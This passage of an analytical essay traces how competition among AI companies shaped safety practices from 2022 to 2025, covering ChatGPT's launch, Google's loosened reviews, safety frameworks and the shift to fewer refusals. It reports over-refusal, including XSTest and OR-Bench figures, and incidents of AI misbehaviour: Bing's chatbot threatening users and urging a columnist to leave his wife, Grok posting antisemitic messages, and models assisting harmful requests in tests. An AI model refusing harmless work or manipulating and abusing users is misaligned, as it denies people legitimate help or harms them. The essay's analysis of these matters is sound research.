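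Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if that answer were harmful or plagiarised. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives these reasons, based on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, told the Post that Google lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. PPC Land reports that in 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a different explanation, that Google had the technology but wasn't organised to move fast enough. Google's delay therefore can't all be treated as a safety measure.

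Google also lost some of its best people because it wouldn't release what they had built, contrary to the idea of a race to the top. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, left to found the chatbot company Character.AI. David Ha, a researcher who left to work on Stable Diffusion, warned that Google might be remembered for training engineers who then launched the technology elsewhere.

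Meta did release chatbots, with poor results. BlenderBot, which it published in August 2022, changed the subject when a user asked about religion but also made racist comments, so its safeguards were blocking harmless conversation without stopping offensive remarks. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that it was boring "because it was made safe". ChatGPT would discuss religion, and LeCun's complaint suggests that Meta saw this permissiveness as part of ChatGPT's appeal.

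In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for summarising and writing about science. Critics found its summaries inaccurate and sometimes biased, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days, although researchers could still obtain the model. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later and was a sensation, although it tended to invent facts in much the same way. One Google employee thought that people saw OpenAI as fresher, with "fewer sins to pay for", and that it could therefore get away with more.

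If that is right, the same mistake harms an established company more than a newcomer. In the two-company example, the established company would have a higher L, so the newcomer would loosen its standards first. But the products also differed. Meta had presented Galactica as a scientific tool, for which false statements are especially damaging, while OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview.

### ChatGPT and the race to answer it

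OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Its staff had expected a low-key launch. Developers could already use the underlying model through OpenAI's paid interface, but the new free web page let anyone talk to a version trained for conversation. More than a million people used it in the first five days.

The company's board had no chance to weigh the risk. Helen Toner, a member at the time, later said that the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. She said this in an interview in which, according to Fortune (2024), she accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of repeated dishonesty. The managers' silence is easier to understand if they really expected little attention, but the most consequential AI release of the period still went ahead without review by the board responsible for overseeing it.

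Less than two weeks after ChatGPT launched, a council of senior Google executives met to review the company's AI products. Later in December, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*, management declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI prototypes and products. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, returned for strategy meetings.

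In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when it released AI. Google would use a "Green Lane" to push the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster, and development teams would conduct some reviews themselves. According to Deccan Herald, which carried part of the report, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year.

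Google lowered its standards more for some products than for others. The presentation listed accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation as priorities for a version of search with a chatbot. It set a lower bar for other products, where Google would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. Meanwhile, Meta employees were circulating memos that urged the company to speed up its own approvals.

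Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing on February 7, 2023, at first for people on a waiting list. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know his company had made Google "dance". Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

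Public embarrassment quickly made Microsoft stricter. On February 17 it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, explaining that long conversations could confuse the model. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60, and it continued to loosen them afterwards.

Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch. Promotional material showed Bard making a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have been reacting as much to the threat from Microsoft as to the mistake. Either way, Google had good reason to be careful before releasing Bard to the public.

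Google asked employees to test Bard before releasing it. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that one called it "a pathological liar". Another said its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. 9to5Google quotes another message from the investigation: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Google opened Bard to the public on March 21 as an experiment, with a waiting list and in only two countries. Bloomberg, which spoke to 18 current and former workers, also reported that Google had told staff responsible for safety and ethics not to get in the way of generative AI products.

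Pichai presented the policy as a balance. After the launch, he told The New York Times, "You will see us be bold and ship things," but promised to be very responsible in how Google did it, Fortune (2023) reports. The staff complaints show that Google knew about serious faults in Bard and accepted them in order to enter the market, though they don't prove that Bard was more dangerous than ChatGPT, which also gave false answers.

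### Which changes were responses to rivals

The timing of each change, and what the company had already planned, help to show which ones were responses to a rival.

| Change | Time since the rival's release | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops the DALL-E 2 waiting list | 5 weeks after Stable Diffusion | Larger batches of invitations since July |
| Google speeds up reviews and accepts more risk | Within 8 weeks of ChatGPT | No reported plan |
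| Microsoft launches the Bing chatbot | 10 weeks after ChatGPT | Work with a newer OpenAI model since summer 2022 |
| Google opens Bard to the public | 16 weeks after ChatGPT | Limited public tests of LaMDA since August 2022 |

Google's review process is the clearest case of a company lowering a standard because of a rival. Google described the change in its own presentation, as part of its response to ChatGPT, and there is no report of an earlier plan for it.

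Google had conceived most of the products before ChatGPT launched. Less than two weeks after the launch, its executives reviewed products including an image studio, a tool for trying on clothes and a video summariser, and that was hardly enough time to come up with them all. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said that the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. Google was therefore already building a chatbot, but ChatGPT very likely affected how fast the company released one and which objections it was prepared to overrule.

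Bing is harder to classify. Microsoft was developing the chatbot before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI was its partner. ChatGPT's success may have moved the launch forward, but the rival Microsoft had in mind was Google, which had at least 90% of the search market. Microsoft had little to lose in search, so it could take a risk that Google had avoided.

Google was also under financial pressure that had little to do with AI. Its search revenue had grown only 4% over the previous year, and Alphabet cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023. This pressure might have led Google to take more risks even without ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain why Google changed its AI reviews in those particular weeks.

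### The case for releasing early

Supporters of public release argue that laboratories can't predict how people will use a product or what will go wrong, so a developer should deal with the risks it can foresee, release a test version and learn from the results. The Bing chatbot illustrates this argument. Microsoft said it hadn't fully foreseen that people would talk to a search engine for entertainment, and the chatbot behaved worst in the long conversations that resulted. Because the model ran on Microsoft's own computers, the company could restrict it within days.

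Public use also produces better models. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told The Washington Post that OpenAI's technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that OpenAI had the advantage of training its models on two years of user ratings, such as a thumbs-down for an unsafe or unsatisfactory answer. Dean's caution had a hidden drawback, since Google was forgoing this kind of feedback while LaMDA stayed mostly inside the company.

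But the same feedback gives companies a reason to hurry. Shazeer reported that engagement at Character.AI rose by more than 30% the first time he applied user feedback. Engagement is a commercial result, and a chatbot can become more engaging without becoming safer. If early release brings both customers and the data to improve the product, it increases the first-mover advantage that drives the race in Choi and colleagues' model.

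Companies can learn some lessons without a public release. Through a partnership, the Middlebury researchers got access to the full GPT-2 model before the public did and studied how extremists could misuse it. Google's employees found Bard's dangerous diving advice before the launch, but the company was unwilling to act on it. The argument for early release is strongest when only large numbers of ordinary users would reveal a product's failures and the company can quickly restrict the product. It is much weaker for open weights like Stable Diffusion's.

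### Claude and the value of a costly signal

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic chose not to release its chatbot in 2022. The company, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research. Anthropic says the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed by the time it opened Claude to customers in March 2023.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discussed this choice in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They asked how outsiders can tell whether a government or an AI company means what it says. Anyone can claim to be careful, so the claim is weak evidence. An act is more convincing if it is a costly signal, one whose drawbacks a less cautious company wouldn't accept.

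The paper describes four ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building testing facilities. It can take on instalment costs, which it has to keep paying. Or it can accept costs that it may later recover, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

Imbrie and colleagues classed Anthropic's delay as an instalment cost, because the company gave up possible revenue that it couldn't get back. They contrasted the delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off. OpenAI also sent a signal by publishing a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, but they thought the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the card.

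Anthropic would have delayed only if it valued avoiding a race more than what it expected to lose by waiting. The delay is therefore strong evidence of caution only if the expected loss was large. In the summer of 2022 hardly anyone, including OpenAI, expected a chatbot to attract a million users in five days, so Anthropic may have expected to lose far less than it seems in hindsight. If so, a much less cautious company might have waited too.

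The delay was also a poor signal at the time because Anthropic didn't explain it publicly until 2023, and rivals can't match restraint they don't know about. They may hear only about the product. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out after word spread that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that account is right, news of Claude contributed to a race even though Anthropic was holding the model back to avoid one. This doesn't make the decision a bad one, since a public launch might have started the race months earlier, but unannounced restraint seems to do little to slow other companies.

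OpenAI's known objection was that the paper could harm the company. According to Futurism, citing a New York Times report, Altman complained to Toner in an email that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. A director who publicly praises a competitor's safety record puts her company in an awkward position, particularly during an investigation. But the objection doesn't address the paper's claim that ChatGPT had led others to cut corners, and Google's presentation is fairly strong evidence for that claim.

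The dispute became part of the struggle in which the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, which cites The New Yorker, Altman had set directors against one another to try to remove Toner. Toner later said that the press had exaggerated the paper's importance and that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman. She left the board after his return. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun to set out their caution in the first written safety frameworks.

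## Safety frameworks and the attempt to compete on caution, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic published the first AI safety framework in September 2023 and hoped its rivals would write their own. OpenAI published one in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Four days later, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would have one. During the same months, other companies were trying to attract users with products that refused fewer requests.

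### How caution might spread

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this kind of imitation a race to the top. His main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is hiring. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques instead of inventing their own.

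Losing staff would then put the same pressure on a company as losing cautious customers did in the two-company example. Recruits may also be better judges of safety than customers. A machine-learning researcher can understand a system card and probably knows people who work at the company. But a rival will copy a practice only if the staff it hopes to gain are worth more than the practice costs. A company might publish its test results to attract staff, but it is much less likely to delay its main product by six months for the same reason.

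Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. He also has a stake in the theory, since it is a large part of his case for founding Anthropic.

He admits that the theory contains a tension, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field. In March 2024, for instance, Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version beat its peers on most of the common benchmarks. That probably made Anthropic's safety practices harder to dismiss, and it also gave OpenAI and Google a new model to beat.

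In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) argues that success weakens the mechanism, because rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic once it competes seriously for their revenue. This seems only partly right. Companies often copy successful competitors, and they avoid practices that would reduce their sales regardless of who introduced them.

### The first three frameworks

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but didn't yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that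 it could copy itself and survive without human help.

Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it did not yet have the safeguards required for a model's level. Before training a level 3 model, it would have to protect the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. It would release one only if world-class experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous topic and failed to get seriously useful help from the model. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

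The tests had to flag a model before training carried it past the danger threshold. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to make the tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. A model that fell just short of triggering them in one round would have four times the effective compute by the next. That is still about two-thirds of the dangerous amount, so Anthropic could stop in time.

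In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic said it measured a model's marginal risk against sources such as search engines and textbooks, but not other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". A rival's release of a dangerous model would therefore not make it acceptable for Anthropic to release one too. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Companies later wrote much broader clauses about competitors.

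In its announcement, Anthropic described a second way competition could improve safety. If a company can't train its next model until it has solved a safety problem, its commercial ambitions give it a reason to solve the problem. This incentive works only while the company believes it would have to stop training if it didn't.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18, less than a month after Sam Altman's return. OpenAI would rate each model's risk before and after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, which was more often than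 Anthropic planned to test.

Under these rules OpenAI could sell a model with high-risk abilities if safeguards, such as limiting access to trusted customers, lowered its risk rating. A new Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and could do so without the group. The board could reverse the decision. It had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, and OpenAI now promised to send it documentation without waiting for a request.

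Google DeepMind's version was the most tentative of the three. It listed "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). One was the ability to speed up AI research significantly at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace at which algorithms improve. DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute. It described five levels of security and four levels of control over deployment, but hadn't yet decided which abilities would require which level. If a model triggered the tests before the safeguards were ready, DeepMind would pause further deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

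*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized DeepMind for often using the word "aim" and never using "commit". The criticism is fair, although DeepMind's statement that it would hold a model back is closer to a commitment than the post suggests.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the three documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). It found that all three companies set capability thresholds and planned to protect model weights more strongly and control use more strictly as models approached those thresholds. The companies also set conditions for halting development and release, and planned to test models during training as well as before release.

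### Sixteen companies in Seoul

On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments opened a summit in Seoul by announcing that 16 companies had agreed to the same safety commitments. According to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable and explain how it had chosen them. It would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

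The commitments were voluntary and each company set its own thresholds, which helps explain how such different companies could all agree. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alongside xAI, Meta, the French start-up Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025. Ten of them were among the original 16 in Seoul. Mistral and Zhipu were not on METR's list.

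### Why the frameworks look alike

In a February 2026 review, part of which MarketNews reposted, Anthropic gave its own policy some of the credit for other companies' safety frameworks. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", though DeepMind took eight months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that Anthropic was first and that eleven other companies followed, but this order doesn't show that they followed because of Anthropic.

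| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | The UK technology secretary asks companies for their safety policies |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its framework |
| September 26, 2023 | ARC Evals, later renamed METR, publishes its general design for such policies |
| October 27, 2023 | Six companies publish the policies the UK asked for |
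| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments |

The basic design came from ARC Evals, a group outside the companies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies* says that such a policy should specify which abilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing would be too dangerous. ARC Evals had been consulting "several parties" about the idea. Anthropic thanked the group for substantial advice. OpenAI acknowledged other organizations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, and linked that phrase to ARC Evals' page rather than to Anthropic's document.

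Governments strongly influenced the timing. The UK government had asked companies about nine areas of safety, including "responsible capability scaling", according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). On October 26, the day before the companies' answers came out, OpenAI announced that it was working on a policy for catastrophic risks. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that DeepMind's framework followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", using the British government's term rather than Anthropic's. DeepMind planned to discuss the framework in Seoul the week after introducing it, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*.

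Dubach suggests that the companies may have developed similar policies in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. This explanation fits DeepMind, and it fits the companies that published only after Seoul even better, since they had promised governments a document by a fixed date. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI had already answered the British request in October, published its policy in December when no summit was near, and credited the earlier policies. Anthropic's example probably influenced OpenAI, if only by showing that a company with investors could promise to pause.

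My best guess is that ARC Evals explains most of the frameworks' design, governments explain most of their timing, and copying from Anthropic explains a smaller part of both. None of the three companies mentioned recruits as a reason. That doesn't rule out Amodei's hiring mechanism, because a company would be unlikely to announce that it changed its policy because candidates were turning it down.

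Companies also gave up little at first by adopting the frameworks. Anthropic said that its commitments didn't alter any current use of Claude, and DeepMind described the risks as beyond the reach of present-day models. In Imbrie and colleagues' terms, the companies were tying their hands, which would burden them only when a model reached a threshold. The spread of frameworks is therefore good evidence that companies will copy a cautious document, but much weaker evidence that they will copy a commercially damaging delay. The commitments also became weaker as they spread. Anthropic committed to pause, while DeepMind allowed itself to choose between a hold and additional protocols.

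Government pressure also had limited effect. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023) compared the six companies' policies with 42 practices the government recommended, and found that the policies fell short. At the first summit, in November 2023, four developers had also agreed to let the government test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit: 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not provided that access by late April.

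### Companies that sold fewer refusals

On September 27, 2023, eight days after Anthropic published its policy, Mistral posted a download link for the weights of its language model Mistral 7B. Mistral said the chat version had no moderation mechanisms. Paul Röttger, a researcher who tests the safety of language models, wrote that after 20 minutes of use he was shocked by how unsafe it was. The lack of safeguards didn't deter investors, who valued the company at about $2 billion that December.

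xAI made permissiveness part of its advertising. It introduced Grok in early November, days after Elon Musk had attended the first AI safety summit in Britain. The company promised a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". X sold access in December as part of its most expensive subscription, at $16 a month.

Musk's demonstration was milder than the slogan. He posted a screenshot in which a user asked how to make cocaine, and Grok listed a few joking steps, such as getting a chemistry degree, before advising against it. This was a refusal in a different tone, with no usable instructions. xAI had noticed that some users disliked being lectured, and a company can respond to that complaint without making its product more dangerous. The promise to answer requests that others rejected went beyond a change of tone, because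 some of those requests were harmful.

Neither Grok nor Mistral 7B conflicted with the new frameworks. Anthropic had limited its policy to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, and dealt with misinformation, bias and toxicity separately. Mistral 7B was much weaker than Claude 2, which Anthropic considered safe enough to sell with ordinary precautions. In its announcement of Grok, xAI promised to work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Companies could therefore become more careful about catastrophes while still competing to tolerate more everyday harms, and xAI and Mistral could sign the Seoul commitments without changing what they sold.

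### Voice Engine

Voice cloning was a clearer test of restraint, because customers were already paying for it. On March 29, 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI had developed the model in late 2022 but had given it to only a few partners, who had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. The company said it was not yet releasing the model widely because of the potential for misuse, and it urged banks to stop using voices to identify their customers. Meta had withheld its speech model Voicebox for similar reasons in June 2023.

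The start-up ElevenLabs sold voice cloning to the public throughout this period. In January 2023, soon after it opened its test version, users cloned celebrities' voices and made them say hateful things. The company responded by limiting cloning to paying customers. A year later, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account of the person who made the recording. The day after the calls, the company announced new funding that valued it at more than $1 billion.

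OpenAI's restraint on voice cloning was a costlier signal than Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022, because ElevenLabs had shown how much the market was worth. OpenAI also explained its decision publicly, so rivals could have matched it. But ElevenLabs had little reason to, because voice cloning was its main business, while OpenAI could still sell a set of ready-made voices. People at risk of having their voices cloned by strangers gained little protection as long as one company was willing to sell the technology, though they were better off than if OpenAI had offered the same tool to its far larger number of users.

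### The tests of GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a faster model that could talk with users aloud, on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was an early trial of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted the tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that some employees felt pressure to finish them in time for the launch. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

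OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the schedule had been tight and said the company was rethinking its approach.

The Wall Street Journal gave a harsher account in September. It reported that staff had nine days, worked 20-hour days and had no time to check their results, because executives wanted to launch before Google's event. According to the Journal's sources, a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. But OpenAI's August system card rated the model medium for persuasion, which the framework allowed.

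These accounts rely on anonymous sources and don't establish that GPT-4o was too dangerous to release. But they are fairly direct evidence that a rival's schedule shortened a safety test, especially since an OpenAI employee agreed that time had been short. The framework did nothing to prevent this, because it specified how often OpenAI should test and which ratings would block a release, but set no minimum time for testing.

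Senior safety staff were leaving OpenAI in the same weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team working on the control of future systems, and they resigned within days of the GPT-4o launch. Sutskever left on friendly terms, but Leike wrote on May 17, the day DeepMind published its framework, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

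Altman answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". In a longer reply, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the company's record and said it was acceptable to delay releases if a model hadn't met its safety standard. On May 28 OpenAI announced that a new board committee that included Altman would review its safety practices within 90 days. Leike announced the same day that he was joining Anthropic.

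## Permissiveness as a selling point, 2025

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta joined xAI in presenting fewer refusals as a product improvement. Many of the refusals they removed had protected nobody, but some of the changes could hurt users or other people. By the spring of 2026, Meta and OpenAI had reversed some of their boldest decisions.

### Looser rules at OpenAI and Google

On February 12 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom" and the principle that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model wasn't causing significant harm. Its models would still refuse to give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but they should answer politically sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. OpenAI also meant the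 new version to list every reason a model should refuse, so an employee's or a model's unease would not be enough to turn a request down.

Two weeks later Sergey Brin told the employees working on Gemini, Google's family of models, in a memo that competition had "accelerated immensely" and "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot", according to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with human-level abilities in every area.) Fortune reports that he also recommended a 60-hour working week. The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* reports his complaint that Google's products had too many filters. Few documents connect competition and permissiveness so directly, since Brin treated fewer filters as one way to win. But the memo wasn't company policy, and in early March TechCrunch found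 that Gemini still declined many political questions that rival chatbots answered.

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in late March, and Sam Altman called it "a new high-water mark for us in allowing creative freedom". Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. ChatGPT had previously refused requests to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive, but it would now accept them. It could also show swastikas in educational or cultural settings and depict public figures unless they had joined an opt-out list. OpenAI kept tighter rules for people under 18.

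Jang expected some people to see this as "OpenAI lowering its safety standards" and thought that description was unfair to the team. That defence is reasonable for swastikas, because distinguishing a history lesson from propaganda requires a better filter. The opt-out list is harder to defend because it moved the work of preventing unwanted pictures from OpenAI to the people depicted, who first had to learn that the list existed. They were less protected as a result, even if the change also made political satire easier.

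The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that xAI's looser restrictions may have put pressure on OpenAI. The timing fits, because Grok had been making pictures of politicians and celebrities since August 2024. But Jang didn't mention rivals, and OpenAI had announced its general shift towards user freedom six weeks earlier.

### When a refusal is a defect

The best argument for loosening restrictions is that over-refusal is a defect in the product. Paul Röttger, the researcher who had been shocked by Mistral 7B, worked with colleagues to build one of the first tests for it, *XSTest* (2023). The test has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process on a computer. It also has 200 harmful prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Llama 2, running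 with Meta's standard instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%.

Cui and colleagues built a much larger test, *OR-Bench* (2024), by having a language model rewrite harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless lookalikes. They selected about 1,000 that several leading models had refused as a hard set, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused roughly 91% of it. Ordinary users rarely write such prompts, so they would have met far fewer refusals. Across more than two dozen models, those that refused the most harmful requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 (1 would mean identical rankings). Up to 2024, developers had made models safer largely by making them refuse more requests of all kinds, and their filters could still be improved a lot.

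OpenAI described one such improvement when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to comply or refuse based on whether a request was acceptable. It trained GPT-5 to judge the safety of its own answer and give as much help as it safely could. Someone who asks how much current it takes to ignite a firework might get general safety advice and a pointer to the manufacturer's manual, without the details that would help a bomber.

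Refusals can also be politically unfair. In early 2023, users found that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but declined to write one praising Donald Trump. Refusing either poem would have done little damage by itself, but refusing only one favours one side. A company can correct this by refusing both requests or answering both, and customers prefer to get an answer.

Jang's argument from autonomy is broader. She wrote that employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what other people may create, and that companies easily overlook the benefits a refusal prevents because nobody sees them. This argument is persuasive when the risk falls on an adult who has chosen it, but it doesn't justify a sexual image of a real person, because the person pictured hasn't chosen the risk.

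### Whether models refused less

Several measurements from this period show fewer refusals over time.

| Measured by | What they counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-3.5's refusals of about 1,000 hard but harmless prompts | 57% (March 2023 version) | 13% (January 2024 version) |
| Meta | Llama's refusals on debated political and social topics | 7% (Llama 3.3) | Under 2% (Llama 4, April 2025) |
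| NewsGuard | Non-answers from ten chatbots to 30 prompts each about false news claims | 31% (August 2024) | 0% (August 2025) |

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it advertised that the model made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. Meta compared its model directly with a rival's, saying that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about as rarely as Grok did.

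NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, measured how chatbots answered when they no longer refused. It gave each chatbot ten false claims, each phrased as an innocent question, a leading question and a request from someone trying to spread the claim. Over the year, the share of answers that repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, and the share that corrected it rose from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard blamed the increase in repeated falsehoods more on web search, which had given the chatbots access to unreliable sites, than on any decision to loosen content rules.

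Other results don't fit a simple decline in refusals. SpeechMap, an anonymous developer's project, asked models to write about contentious subjects and used other models to judge whether they had complied. In April 2025 Grok 3 complied with 96% of the requests, compared with an average of 71%. But OpenAI's models had become less willing to discuss politics over time, and GPT-4.1, released that month, only partly reversed this. Results also depend on the prompts. In November Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of political requests written from opposing viewpoints. Llama 4 refused 9% of the time, the most of the six, although Meta had reported under 2% on its own questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% and Grok 4 almost none.

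Fewer refusals sometimes came with more harmful output. In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than the previous version on automated tests of Google's content rules, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for image prompts. Google attributed this partly to errors in the tests and partly to the model following instructions more faithfully, including bad ones. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, resisted them at least as well as Claude. Models from the same company can therefore differ considerably in how permissive they are.

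Refusals of harmless and politically awkward requests probably fell across most of the industry between 2023 and 2025, as companies loosened the rules that customers complained about. They still tightened rules that their safety frameworks covered, such as those on biological weapons, for which Anthropic and OpenAI both added stricter filters in mid-2025.

### Grok's modes and Meta's private rules

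xAI turned permissiveness into named features. In February 2025 it gave Grok's voice mode an "Unhinged" personality that swore at users. In July it added Ani, an anime girlfriend who would strip to her underwear on command, only a week after Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Desmarais (2025), in *Elon Musk’s Grok releases two new ‘AI companions,’ including an anime girlfriend*, reports that app stores still rated Grok as suitable for teenagers. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, said that with little testing one of its employees got Ani to describe itself as a child.

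In August, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video tool with a Spicy mode. Musk promoted the tool as "optimized for maximum fun", according to Ticong (2025) in *From Taylor to Scarlett*. RAINN's *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* quotes a reporter from The Verge who got topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first attempt, without asking for nudity. She contrasted Grok Imagine with Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora, which had safeguards against both sexual content and fake celebrity videos.

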